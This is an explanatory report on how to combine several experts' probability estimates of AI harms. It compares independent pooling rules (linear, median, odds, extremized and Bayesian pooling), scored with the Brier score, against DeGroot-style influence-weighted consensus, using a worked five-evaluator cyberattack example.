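# Combining experts' estimates of AI risk: independent pooling and influence-weighted consensus

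## The problem: several evaluators, one risk estimate

An AI risk estimate is a judgment of how likely an AI system is to cause or enable a particular harm, usually within a fixed period. Engineers estimating the risks of aircraft or nuclear reactors can draw on decades of failure records. For AI, those records are short or missing, so risk analysts often ask experts for their probabilities, a practice called expert elicitation. A group of evaluators who each estimate the same quantity is called a panel. Its members may be AI researchers, security specialists, practised forecasters or, more recently, language models, and their estimates often differ by large factors. A regulator or developer needs a single estimate to act on.

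### Why panels, and why a number

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces the shortage of evidence to several causes. Advanced AI has little history, and outside researchers often have no access to a model's internals. Developers also build current systems by fitting billions of parameters to data, so engineers have no blueprint for predicting how a system will behave.

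The gap is widest for the worst outcomes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for a record would mean waiting for the catastrophes the models are meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, see expert judgment partly as compensation for weak tests, not as a cure for the missing records. A benchmark can show that a capability exists, but experts then have to judge what it would do in the world. They also struggle to give informed answers without some data to anchor them.

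*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for preferring figures to phrases such as "significant risk", and two of them matter most here. First, officials can compare a figure with a limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody could check a verbal rating against that. Second, people can notice when a figure is wrong. A forecast of "significantly" more damage fits almost any outcome, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and the yearly totals don't increase, its builders know they need to revise it.

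People give a figure too much weight because it looks precise, a danger that Touzet and colleagues call quantitative bias. Some of the same researchers modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), and they advised readers not to base decisions on the exact figures yet.

Other panels have estimated the probability of far larger harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, they estimated at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm (such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) over five years if current trends continue.

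### Agreement, accuracy and legitimacy

A panel can achieve agreement, accuracy or legitimacy, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. Agreement means the members endorse the same figure. Accuracy means the figure is close to the truth. Legitimacy means the people who live with the decision can accept how the panel reached it.

In *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, a survey of formal models of group judgment, Martini and Sprenger (2015) use an example to distinguish fairness from accuracy. Letting one member dictate the answer fails most tests of fairness, but it may be an acceptable way to reach the truth if that member is by far the most competent. Jackson and colleagues write that even where a language model forecasts as well as human experts, policymakers may view its output with more suspicion, because human experts have an institutional standing that software lacks.

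Agreement is the easiest of these to observe, so it is easy to overrate. Five people who have read the same flawed report may agree immediately. From here on, this report focuses mainly on accuracy and covers agreement and legitimacy where they affect accuracy or compete with it.

### Two ways to reach one estimate

Martini and Sprenger divide the methods of forming a group judgment by whether the members revise their own beliefs on the way. In independent pooling they do not. Each evaluator answers before seeing anyone else's answer, and an analyst combines the answers by a fixed formula such as an average. (There are several formulas, and on the same answers they can give quite different results.)

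In influence-weighted consensus, each member revises their estimate toward those of the colleagues they trust, perhaps over several rounds, until the panel shares one estimate. That estimate weights each initial opinion by its holder's influence. The same five initial opinions can therefore produce a different estimate if the panel trusts a different person.

Both methods can weight experts unequally. An analyst who pools estimates may give a proven forecaster double weight, but writes the weights down. In a consensus, the weights result from who listens to whom, and often nobody records them.

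Real procedures tend to mix the two. Murray and colleagues put one of their attack scenarios to nine cybersecurity specialists, who gave estimates, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then estimated again. After the discussion their answers were no longer independent, but the specialists did not have to agree. The analysts combined the individual answers by simulation.

### Random error, bias and correlated error

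Whether it helps to let evaluators talk depends on the kind of error they make. Write *t* for the true value and *xᵢ* for the answer of evaluator *i*. The answer then splits into three parts:

*xᵢ* = *t* + *b* + *eᵢ*

Here *b* is bias, the average error of evaluators of this sort, and *eᵢ* is evaluator *i*'s remaining deviation. For a one-off event, *t* is an idealization, because the attack will either happen or not, and nobody ever observes a "true 10%". One can read *t* as the probability that a perfect judge would give on all the evidence available today.

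Random error is a deviation in one evaluator's estimate that is independent of the others' deviations. For example, an evaluator who read about a failed attack that morning might give a low estimate, while another who read about a successful attack might give a high one. In a large panel, such deviations tend to cancel.

Bias is a tendency of the whole panel to err in the same direction. If every member relies on incident reports from companies that leave out their failures, every estimate will tend to be too low, and adding evaluators who read the same reports will not correct this.

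Correlated error means that some members tend to err in the same direction. For instance, when one of two evaluators who trained in the same team overrates attackers, the other usually does too, so their two answers together give less information than answers from two evaluators who trained separately.

Conversation can change this mixture for better or worse. A member who knows something useful can correct the others and bring everyone closer to *t*, but a confident member who is wrong can mislead them. Errors that were independent before the meeting then become correlated, and averaging the final answers will not undo that correlation.

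### Calibration and the Brier score

Measuring accuracy requires comparing stated probabilities with what happened. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) gives the usual example: over a long period, it should rain on about 20% of the days for which a forecaster announced a 20% chance. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who announces 20% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

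The Brier score also registers that failure. It goes back to Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which he wrote at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Certainty in the right outcome scores 0, certainty in the wrong one scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who announces 20% every day averages 0.16, while one who could tell wet days from dry ones with certainty would get 0. (Some studies add the squared gap for "no" to the one for "yes", which doubles every score.)

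In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records. One question was about the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' estimate scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, and the experts' scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. An answer of 50% would have scored much better, at 0.25. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. This looks more like bias than bad luck, although four questions about one fast-moving technology are far from independent tests.

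The score has a further property that makes it useful for panels: an evaluator can't expect to gain by shading an answer. If she believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She cannot control the last term. The other term is smallest when *p* = *q*, so her best policy is to state what she believes.

### Questions that resolve and questions that do not

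A forecast can be scored only against a known outcome. A question is resolvable if people will know the answer by some date and can agree on it. One example is whether any model will pass a stated mark on a named benchmark by the end of December. *ForecastBench* (2024), a standing test of forecasts by language models, uses questions of this kind. Some have horizons ranging from a week to ten years, and the operators check nightly which events have occurred.

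For other questions, no outcome will ever show whether an expert's answer was sound. One example is the success rate of a hypothetical attacker who has help from an AI system. Murray and colleagues needed such quantities, and they note that nobody can run a realistic trial in which the most capable state-backed groups attack espionage targets with and without AI. Nor can anyone run a trial on a system that does not exist yet.

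The boundary depends on wording and record-keeping as much as on the subject. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) classifies a question as bad if the event could well happen without being reported before the resolution date. Cyberattacks fit that description. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, as Jackson and colleagues observe.

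When an outcome is missing, one way to judge evaluators is by their record on questions that did resolve. The 2022 tournament provides a first test, since 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views of long-run risk, so their records gave little help in deciding whose view of catastrophic risk to believe.

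Another substitute is to score forecasters against other forecasters' predictions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, asked skilled forecasters to predict the median forecast of a separate group, and rewarded them for coming close. In a randomized experiment, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with no accuracy score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

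The rule rewards agreement, even when nobody has done the work. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They win if all three do serious modelling and answer 500 million, but they also win if all three lazily answer zero. The remedy is to include at least one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent, which leaves hard work as the only stable strategy. This relies on everyone expecting diligent people to reach the same answer, which is a strong assumption for AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one group of participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other group put it at 0.12%.

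### Five evaluators and a cyberattack

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Five evaluators, A to E, separately estimate the probability that a given AI system enables a specified serious cyberattack within a year. Their estimates are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The highest is thirty times the lowest, a modest spread compared with the disagreement over existential catastrophe.

For the question to resolve, its wording would have to identify the attack and say who decides whether the system "enabled" it, as opposed to merely being in use at the time. Suppose that it does. Each evaluator's Brier score then depends only on what happens during the year:

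| Evaluator | Estimate | Score if no attack | Score if attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| B | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| C | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| D | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.6400 |
| E | 60% | 0.3600 | 0.1600 |

A has the best score after a quiet year, and E has the best score after an attack. C doesn't have the best score in either case, even if the true probability was 10%, as C estimated. C's advantage would show only over many independent questions. If each had a true probability of 10%, an evaluator who always answered like C would average 0.0900, and one who always answered like A would average 0.0964. That gap would reach twice its standard error after about 225 resolved questions.

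## Pooling estimates made independently

Evaluators A to E estimated the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, each without seeing the other answers. An analyst who has to report one figure can choose among several formulas. The three simplest give 19.4%, 11.9% and 10%, and a popular correction lowers the 11.9% to 4.7%.

### The linear pool, the median and the odds pool

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

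*P* = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *wₙpₙ*

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. An analyst can base them on scores from test questions or, as here, give all five evaluators the same weight. The pooled estimate is then (2 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 60)/5 = 19.4%.

The median is the middle answer once the analyst has sorted them by size, which here is C's 10%.

The odds pool uses odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With equal weights, the analyst takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back to a probability:

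*O* = (*o₁* × *o₂* × … × *oₙ*)^(1/*n*),  *P* = *O*/(1 + *O*)

The five evaluators' odds are 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.1111, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is 0.135, which corresponds to a probability of 0.135/1.135 = 11.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the "log odds") and converting back gives the same result. For a single yes-or-no question, the odds pool is the same as the geometric pool discussed in *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), a survey of such rules.

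The rules differ most in how they treat extreme answers:

| Rule | All five answers | Without E | E says 90% | A says 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 19.4% | 9.3% | 25.4% | 19.0% |
| Median | 10.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Odds pool | 11.9% | 6.9% | 16.2% | 5.1% |

E's 60% accounts for 12 of the linear pool's 19.4 percentage points. Without E, the linear pool drops by more than half, the odds pool by about two fifths, and the median by a quarter. The odds pool is more sensitive than the linear pool to very low estimates. If A becomes a hundred times more confident that nothing will happen, the linear pool barely moves, while the odds pool falls by more than half. A single answer of 0% would force the odds pool to 0%, whatever the other four evaluators think, so an analyst who uses it has to exclude such answers or set a floor.

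Which method is preferable depends on why the answers differ. If A has inside knowledge of the system's safeguards, the difference between 2% and 0.02% is informative, but it barely changes the linear pool. If E misread the question, the median limits the effect of the mistake. Sometimes evaluators have different scenarios in mind. If A assumed that the developer would restrict access, E assumed a public release, and the two scenarios are equally likely, then the probability of an attack is the average of 2% and 60%, or 31%. The odds pool would wrongly give 14.9%.

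For many questions, the choice between the linear pool and the odds pool hardly matters. In simulated panels of ten whose answers mostly lay between 10% and 90%, the two results typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points. With answers between about 1% and 99%, the gap reached 18 points. Estimates of rare harms are often close to 0%, where even a small gap in percentage points can make one pooled estimate several times the other.

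### A guarantee for the linear pool

Whatever the experts' skill, the squared error of their average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of their individual estimates. It is smaller by exactly the variance of those estimates, a result Elkin and Pettigrew present as the Diversity Prediction Theorem. On a yes-or-no question, the squared error is the Brier score, so the theorem applies to linear pools of probabilities.

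If no attack happens, the five evaluators' Brier scores average 0.083 and the linear pool scores 0.038. If an attack happens, the evaluators average 0.695 and the linear pool scores 0.650. In both cases, the linear pool beats the expected score of a randomly chosen evaluator by 0.045, which is the variance of the evaluators' answers. No other estimate guarantees as large an improvement. The odds pool scores much better than the linear pool if no attack happens (0.014), but worse than the expected score of a randomly chosen evaluator if one does (0.776).

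This guarantee is specific to the Brier score. Another common measure, the log score, is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. Under the log score, the odds pool offers the largest guaranteed gain over a random evaluator, 0.137 in this example. An analyst who thinks the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters has a reason to prefer both the log score and the odds pool.

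Doing better than a randomly chosen panel member is also a weak standard. Five evaluators with separate evidence know more together than any one of them, and averaging their estimates makes poor use of that combined knowledge.

### Extremizing

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this often improves forecasts.

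Their first reason is that errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean toward 50%, even if as many evaluators err upward as downward. If the best available probability is 99%, an evaluator can err upward by at most one point but downward by as much as 99. This doesn't affect the median, and it arguably doesn't affect the odds pool either, because log odds have no upper or lower limit.

Baron and colleagues were therefore puzzled to find that extremizing improved medians as well. They suggest that evaluators temper their answers because they know they are missing information. An evaluator whose few pieces of evidence all point the same way may still say 60%, because the evidence she hasn't seen could point the other way. This is sensible and can improve her score. But if everyone on the panel says 60% and each has different evidence, someone who knew all of it could be far more confident.

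In this model, each evaluator multiplies her log odds by a factor *c* below 1 to allow for what she doesn't know. Raising the odds to the power *a* multiplies the log odds by *a*, so *a* = 1/*c* reverses the shrinking. If evaluators keep two thirds of their log odds, the right power is 1.5. If they have all the available evidence, they have no reason to shrink their log odds, and the right power is 1.

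With *a* = 1.5, the odds of 0.135 in the example become 0.135^1.5 = 0.050, and the estimate falls from 11.9% to 4.7%. The same correction lowers the linear pool from 19.4% to 10.6% and the median from 10% to 3.6%. Extremizing in this form lowers every estimate that is already below 50%, so any harm the panel considers unlikely will appear even less likely. A regulator with a 5% limit would stop the system based on the original odds pool but allow it based on the corrected one.

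### Extreme relative to what?

The direction of that correction depends on the assumption that evaluators pull their answers toward 50%. In the town where it rains one day in five, one forecaster announces 20% every day, and another can tell wet days from dry ones with certainty. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their average is 60% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. But it always rains after a 60% and never after a 10%, so the average is not extreme enough in either direction. It stays too close to the base rate (the frequency of rain over all days), which is 20%, rather than 50%.

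Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ varies too little around the base rate. A calibrated forecast that draws on more information varies more from one occasion to the next. A forecast that used everything the panel knew would therefore vary at least as much as that of its best-informed member, but averaging reduces variation. They conclude that extremizing should move an estimate away from the base rate, and that moving it away from 50% is reliably right only for events that happen half the time. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the correction should raise the forecast.

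For the odds pool, a version of this correction is

*O*′ = *O*_base × (*O*/*O*_base)^*a*

where *O*_base is the odds that correspond to the base rate. Suppose that attacks of the specified kind follow the release of 5% of comparable systems. With *a* = 1.5, the panel's 11.9% then becomes 17.8%, where the standard formula gave 4.7%. The two corrections start from the same answers and use the same power, yet they move the estimate in opposite directions.

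Nobody knows the base rate for most AI harms. But an expert who gives a 10% chance to a harm that has never happened probably started from a low figure and moved up. If so, lowering the panel's estimate further is the opposite of what the theory recommends.

The power is uncertain too. Baron and colleagues found data sets in which the best power was below 1, presumably because the forecasters had been much too confident. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) also shows that the best combination is sometimes less extreme than the average. In the model used in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), however, slightly extremizing a pooled forecast is more likely to improve it than to harm it.

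Extremizing is easiest to defend when the evaluators have separate evidence, a base rate exists, and the analyst has fitted the exponent to many resolved questions of the same kind. It is dangerous when the evaluators have all read the same reports, because their agreement then adds little evidence. It is also dangerous when the harm is rare and the analyst extremizes away from 50% out of habit.

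### Treating opinions as data

Bayesian aggregation addresses these problems directly. The analyst starts with her own probability and treats the evaluators' answers as evidence, much as a doctor treats test results. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give the rule, in which the person doing the updating goes by the name of "supra Bayesian":

Pr(event | answers) ∝ Pr(answers | event) × Pr(event)

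The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst computes the right-hand side for "attack" and for "no attack", then scales the two results to add up to 1. The difficult term is Pr(answers | event). She must estimate the probability that A would answer 2%, B 5% and so on if an attack were coming, and the probability of those same answers if it were not. To do this, she needs a model of all the answers together, including how strongly they depend on each other.

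Suppose the base rate is 1% and two evaluators both say 10%. Each has raised the odds from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11. If both relied on the same report, the second answer adds nothing, and the probability is 10%. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the factors multiply, and the odds become 121/99, a probability of 55%. Extremizing the same two answers away from 50%, with *a* = 2, gives 1.2%.

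Under these assumptions, the base-rate formula above is a simple Bayesian model, and *a* expresses how far the evidence overlaps. It runs from 1, when everyone has the same evidence, up to the number of evaluators, when nobody shares any. For the five evaluators it gives:

| Power *a* | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (evidence fully shared) | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 17.8% |
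| 5 (evidence fully separate) | 0.004% | 85% |

A sensible analyst would not report 85% here, because that figure assumes that all five evaluators are perfectly calibrated and started from the same 5%, and it is high mostly because of E's estimate. But the table shows how much information a simple average leaves out. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a related result. An official may be willing to adopt either of two experts' figures if she hears only that one. If she thinks the experts might disagree, she cannot coherently also adopt their average whenever she hears both.

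The Bayesian method is the best founded of those discussed here, and usually the hardest to carry out. An analyst can estimate the dependence between evaluators if they have all answered many of the same earlier questions and those questions have resolved. Panels on AI risk seldom have such a history, so she would have to guess the dependence as well as the base rate. Her guesses would then affect the result as much as the panel's answers, although she would have stated them explicitly.

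### Results on resolved questions

The largest comparison of these rules uses 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The table gives average Brier scores, first with every forecaster weighted equally and then with more weight on recent forecasts:

| Rule | Equal weights | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
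| Odds pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Odds pool, extremized away from 50% (*a* about 1.5) | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Odds pool, extremized away from the base rate of 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Of these questions, 36% resolved "yes", and answering 36% every time would have scored 0.230. All the pools did far better, and the differences between them are small by comparison. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily helped about as much as any change of formula.

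As the theory predicts, the odds pool scored better than the linear pool, and extremizing helped most when it started from the base rate. But the last two rows overstate the benefit of extremizing, because the power of 1.5 and the base rate of 36% both came from the test questions and nobody could have known them in advance. On a slightly smaller set of these questions, extremizing with a power of 2.5 did no better than the plain odds pool on the Brier score and did worse on the log score (0.43 against 0.41, where lower is better).

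In a fairer test, the power was chosen using the previous 100 questions and scored on later ones. Over roughly 200 questions, the extremized pool performed almost the same as the plain one. One likely reason is that the Metaculus community was clearly underconfident before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards, so a power that suited the old forecasts was too high for the new ones. Metaculus users can usually see the community's current forecast, so their answers are not strictly independent.

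The other evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. In a geopolitical forecasting project with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions, the extremized odds pool had the best Brier score, and the plain odds pool did better than the mean and the median. As before, the test's ability to distinguish the methods depended on its data. In a 1978 experiment, eleven groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions. The linear and odds pools performed about equally well, but no answer lay below 5% or above 95%.

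This supports the odds pool as a default for ordinary forecasting questions, but it is much weaker evidence about rare harms. More than a third of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", and the Brier score is not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the right probability is 11.9% and the analyst reports 4.7%, her expected score worsens by only about 0.005. A rule could understate every small risk by more than half and still score well in such a test.

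### Formal properties

Theorists have also compared pooling rules by asking what properties a good rule should have. The mathematics is clear, but several of these properties are less desirable than they first appear.

Unanimity means that if all evaluators hold the same probabilities, the pool matches them. Extremizing violates this. For example, if five evaluators all say 10%, the pooled estimate is 3.6%. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case in which a violation seems right. A doctor who is 97% sure of a dose learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. Her confidence should arguably rise above 97%, but an average of the two estimates can't be higher than 97%.

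Another property is whether pooling agrees with marginalizing, which means finding the probability of a broad event by adding up the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen. The linear pool gives the same answer whether the analyst adds first or pools first, but the odds pool, extended to questions with several outcomes, does not. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, one forecaster gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and another gives the reverse, so both put the chance of no rain at 1/2. If the analyst pools "rain" against "no rain", the chance of no rain stays at 50%, but if she pools the three outcomes separately, it rises to about 51.5%. Splitting "serious cyberattack" into attacks on hospitals and attacks on power grids can change the pooled probability of a serious cyberattack in the same way.

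The median has a worse problem when there are several outcomes, because the medians may not add up to 100%. If three evaluators each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the total is 30%.

Pooling and updating agree, a property called "external Bayesianity", when the result is the same whether the evaluators update on new evidence before the analyst pools their probabilities or the analyst pools first and then updates. The odds pool has this property if the analyst pools the detailed outcomes, and the linear pool lacks it. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who learn that the horse Sugar won yesterday. Suppose Daniel had given that win a 90% chance and Fang 10%, and that, given the win, Daniel gives Sugar a 60% chance today and Fang 20%. If both update first, the linear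 pool for today's race is 40%. If the analyst pools first and then updates, it is 56%. The odds pool is 38% in either order.

The linear pool's behaviour is easier to defend than it looks. The 56% comes from giving Daniel nine times Fang's weight, in proportion to the probability each gave to yesterday's result. Daniel arguably deserves more weight because he has just made the better prediction, which a rule that keeps their weights equal doesn't take into account.

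No rule can have all these properties. Any rule that satisfies unanimity and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the evaluators' probabilities for that event must be a linear pool. A linear pool can agree with updating in every case only if one evaluator has all the weight, which makes that person a dictator. Similarly, Pennock and Wellman report that a rule that satisfies unanimity and agrees with updating must be a geometric pool.

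Both families can also fail to preserve independence that everyone agrees on. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two people agree that two events are independent. One gives both events 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. The linear pool gives the events 65% and 55%, so if they were independent, the probability of both happening would be 35.75%. The pool instead gives 36.5%, because averaging has created a correlation that neither person believes in. The geometric pool avoids this with two events, but not in general. The difference is small here, but a model of a cyberattack may multiply the probabilities of many steps. Pooling the estimates for each step can then give a different result from pooling the evaluators' final answers, so the model's builders have to choose between them.

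### Publishing the answers beside the pooled figure

One "rule" on Elkin and Pettigrew's list does satisfy every property. It keeps all the individual opinions as a set instead of merging them, so it avoids the problems that merging causes. When the evaluators update on new evidence, their opinions in the set change in the same way, and the set preserves any independence that all of them accept.

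A regulator can't tell from a set of probabilities whether the risk exceeds a limit. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that one expert with an unsupported view can also stretch a panel's range to 1%–99%, which is almost uninformative. No one has found a fully satisfactory way to score a set's accuracy, as the Brier score does for a single probability.

These objections count against replacing the pooled figure with a set or a bare range, but much less against publishing every answer beside it. A panel whose five members all said 19.4% would have the same linear pool as A to E, but a regulator would have good reason to treat the two panels differently. Three of A to E put the risk at 10% or less, while E thinks an attack is more likely than not, so the regulator might then ask E to explain that estimate.

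Full publication also lets readers check how much the result depends on the pooling rule. If the limit were 15%, the linear pool would exceed it, while the odds pool and the median would not. Anyone who saw only "11.9%" would not know that the analyst's choice of rule had determined whether the estimate exceeded the limit. With all five answers, readers can recompute the pool with another rule, leave out an evaluator they distrust, or apply their own base rate.

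## How influence turns different opinions into one

Suppose evaluators A to E compare their estimates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% and form an influence-weighted consensus, instead of leaving an analyst to pool their answers. In the example below, the consensus can be as low as 8.2% or as high as 45.5%, depending on whom the evaluators trust.

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of this process in 1974. Martini and Sprenger note that the psychologist John French had used similar mathematics in 1956 to describe power within groups.

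### Repeated averaging

In DeGroot's model, each evaluator divides a total weight of 1 among the panel's members, including themselves. Write *wᵢⱼ* for the trust weight that evaluator *i* puts on evaluator *j*. The table of all these weights is the influence network. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the current ones:

*xᵢ*(new) = *wᵢ₁x₁* + *wᵢ₂x₂* + … + *wᵢₙxₙ*

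*The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes the same rule for larger networks, where people hear only their neighbours' opinions. Here too, the weights stay the same from round to round.

Suppose that E is the hub, the evaluator with the most influence. E puts 0.8 on E's own estimate and 0.05 on each colleague's. The other four each put 0.5 on themselves and 0.5 on E:

| | Weight on A | on B | on C | on D | on E |
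|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

In the first round, A moves from 2% to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60% = 31%. E comes down only to 49.9%. Repeating the calculation gives these estimates, in per cent:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
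| Start | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 19.4 | 58.0 |
| 1 | 31.0 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 44.9 | 46.8 | 43.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 44.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 0.6 |
| Limit | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 0 |

Most of the change comes in the first round. The panel's mean nearly doubles and the range shrinks by two thirds, although nobody has any new evidence about the AI system. An analyst who collected answers only after this round would see five people in rough agreement, at 31% to 50%, and would not see that four of them had started at 20% or below.

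### Influence weights

There is a shortcut to the last row of the table. Write *πⱼ* for evaluator *j*'s influence weight, the share of the final estimate that comes from *j*'s initial opinion. The influence weights add up to 1 and satisfy

*πⱼ* = *π₁w₁ⱼ* + *π₂w₂ⱼ* + … + *πₙwₙⱼ*

for every *j*. An evaluator's influence is thus the sum of the trust that each panel member puts in them, multiplied by that member's own influence. Mathematicians call such a set of weights the stationary distribution of the table, because another round of averaging leaves it unchanged.

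These weights give the consensus because the average of the estimates, weighted by *π₁* to *πₙ*, stays the same from round to round even as the individual estimates change. After one more round, the current estimate *xⱼ* enters this average with weight *π₁w₁ⱼ* + … + *πₙwₙⱼ*, which equals *πⱼ* by the equation above. Once all the estimates are equal, they must therefore equal the weighted average of the initial estimates.

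For the hub, the equation is *π* = 0.8*π* + 0.5(1 − *π*), because the other four hold the remaining 1 − *π* between them and each puts half their weight on the hub. The solution is *π* = 5/7, or about 71%. The others get 1/14 each, about 7%. With E as the hub, the consensus is

(5/7) × 60% + (1/14) × (2% + 5% + 10% + 20%) = 45.5%

If another evaluator takes E's place and the trust weights keep the same pattern, the result changes:

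| Hub | Hub's initial estimate | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8.2% |
| B | 5% | 10.1% |
| C | 10% | 13.4% |
| D | 20% | 19.8% |
| E | 60% | 45.5% |

A regulator with a 15% limit would allow the system if the panel deferred to A, B or C, but stop it if the panel deferred to D or E. A hub can make the consensus more or less accurate, depending on the evaluators' errors, which the next section examines.

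### When the panel converges, and how fast

Repeated averaging doesn't always lead to agreement. If A and E each adopted the other's estimate completely, they would swap 2% and 60% forever. Two groups that listened only to their own members would settle on two separate figures. DeGroot's condition rules out both cases by requiring that, after some number of rounds, at least one evaluator's initial opinion has a positive weight in everyone's estimate. The hub example meets this condition after one round because everyone puts at least half their weight on the hub.

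The speed depends on how similar the rows of the trust table are. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, use two older results that put a limit on the range of opinions after each round. To find it, take two evaluators, compare the weights they put on each panel member, and add up the smaller weight in each comparison. The sum is their overlap. If *γ* is the smallest overlap between any two evaluators, then

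new range ≤ (1 − *γ*) × old range

In the hub example, the weights A and B assign overlap only in the 0.5 that each gives E, so *γ* = 0.5 and the range at least halves every round. The range shrinks even faster at first, because the gap between E and the average of the others shrinks by 70% each round.

A panel whose members mostly trust themselves converges far more slowly. If each member puts a weight of 0.96 on their own opinion and 0.01 on each colleague's, the range of estimates shrinks by only 5% per round. It is still 45 percentage points after five rounds and takes 80 rounds to fall below one point. The eventual consensus would be 19.4%, the same as the equal-weight linear pool, but no real panel would meet enough times to reach it. For a panel that holds only one or two rounds, the speed of convergence can therefore matter as much as the influence weights.

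### Where influence comes from

An evaluator can become influential by having more connections. Suppose that E chairs the panel and hears everyone, while the others hear only E. Everyone gives equal weight to each opinion they know, including their own. E now puts a weight of only 0.2 on E's own estimate but still ends up with 5/13 of the influence (38%), and the consensus is 28.8%. E has this influence because the others hear nobody else, not because they chose to defer.

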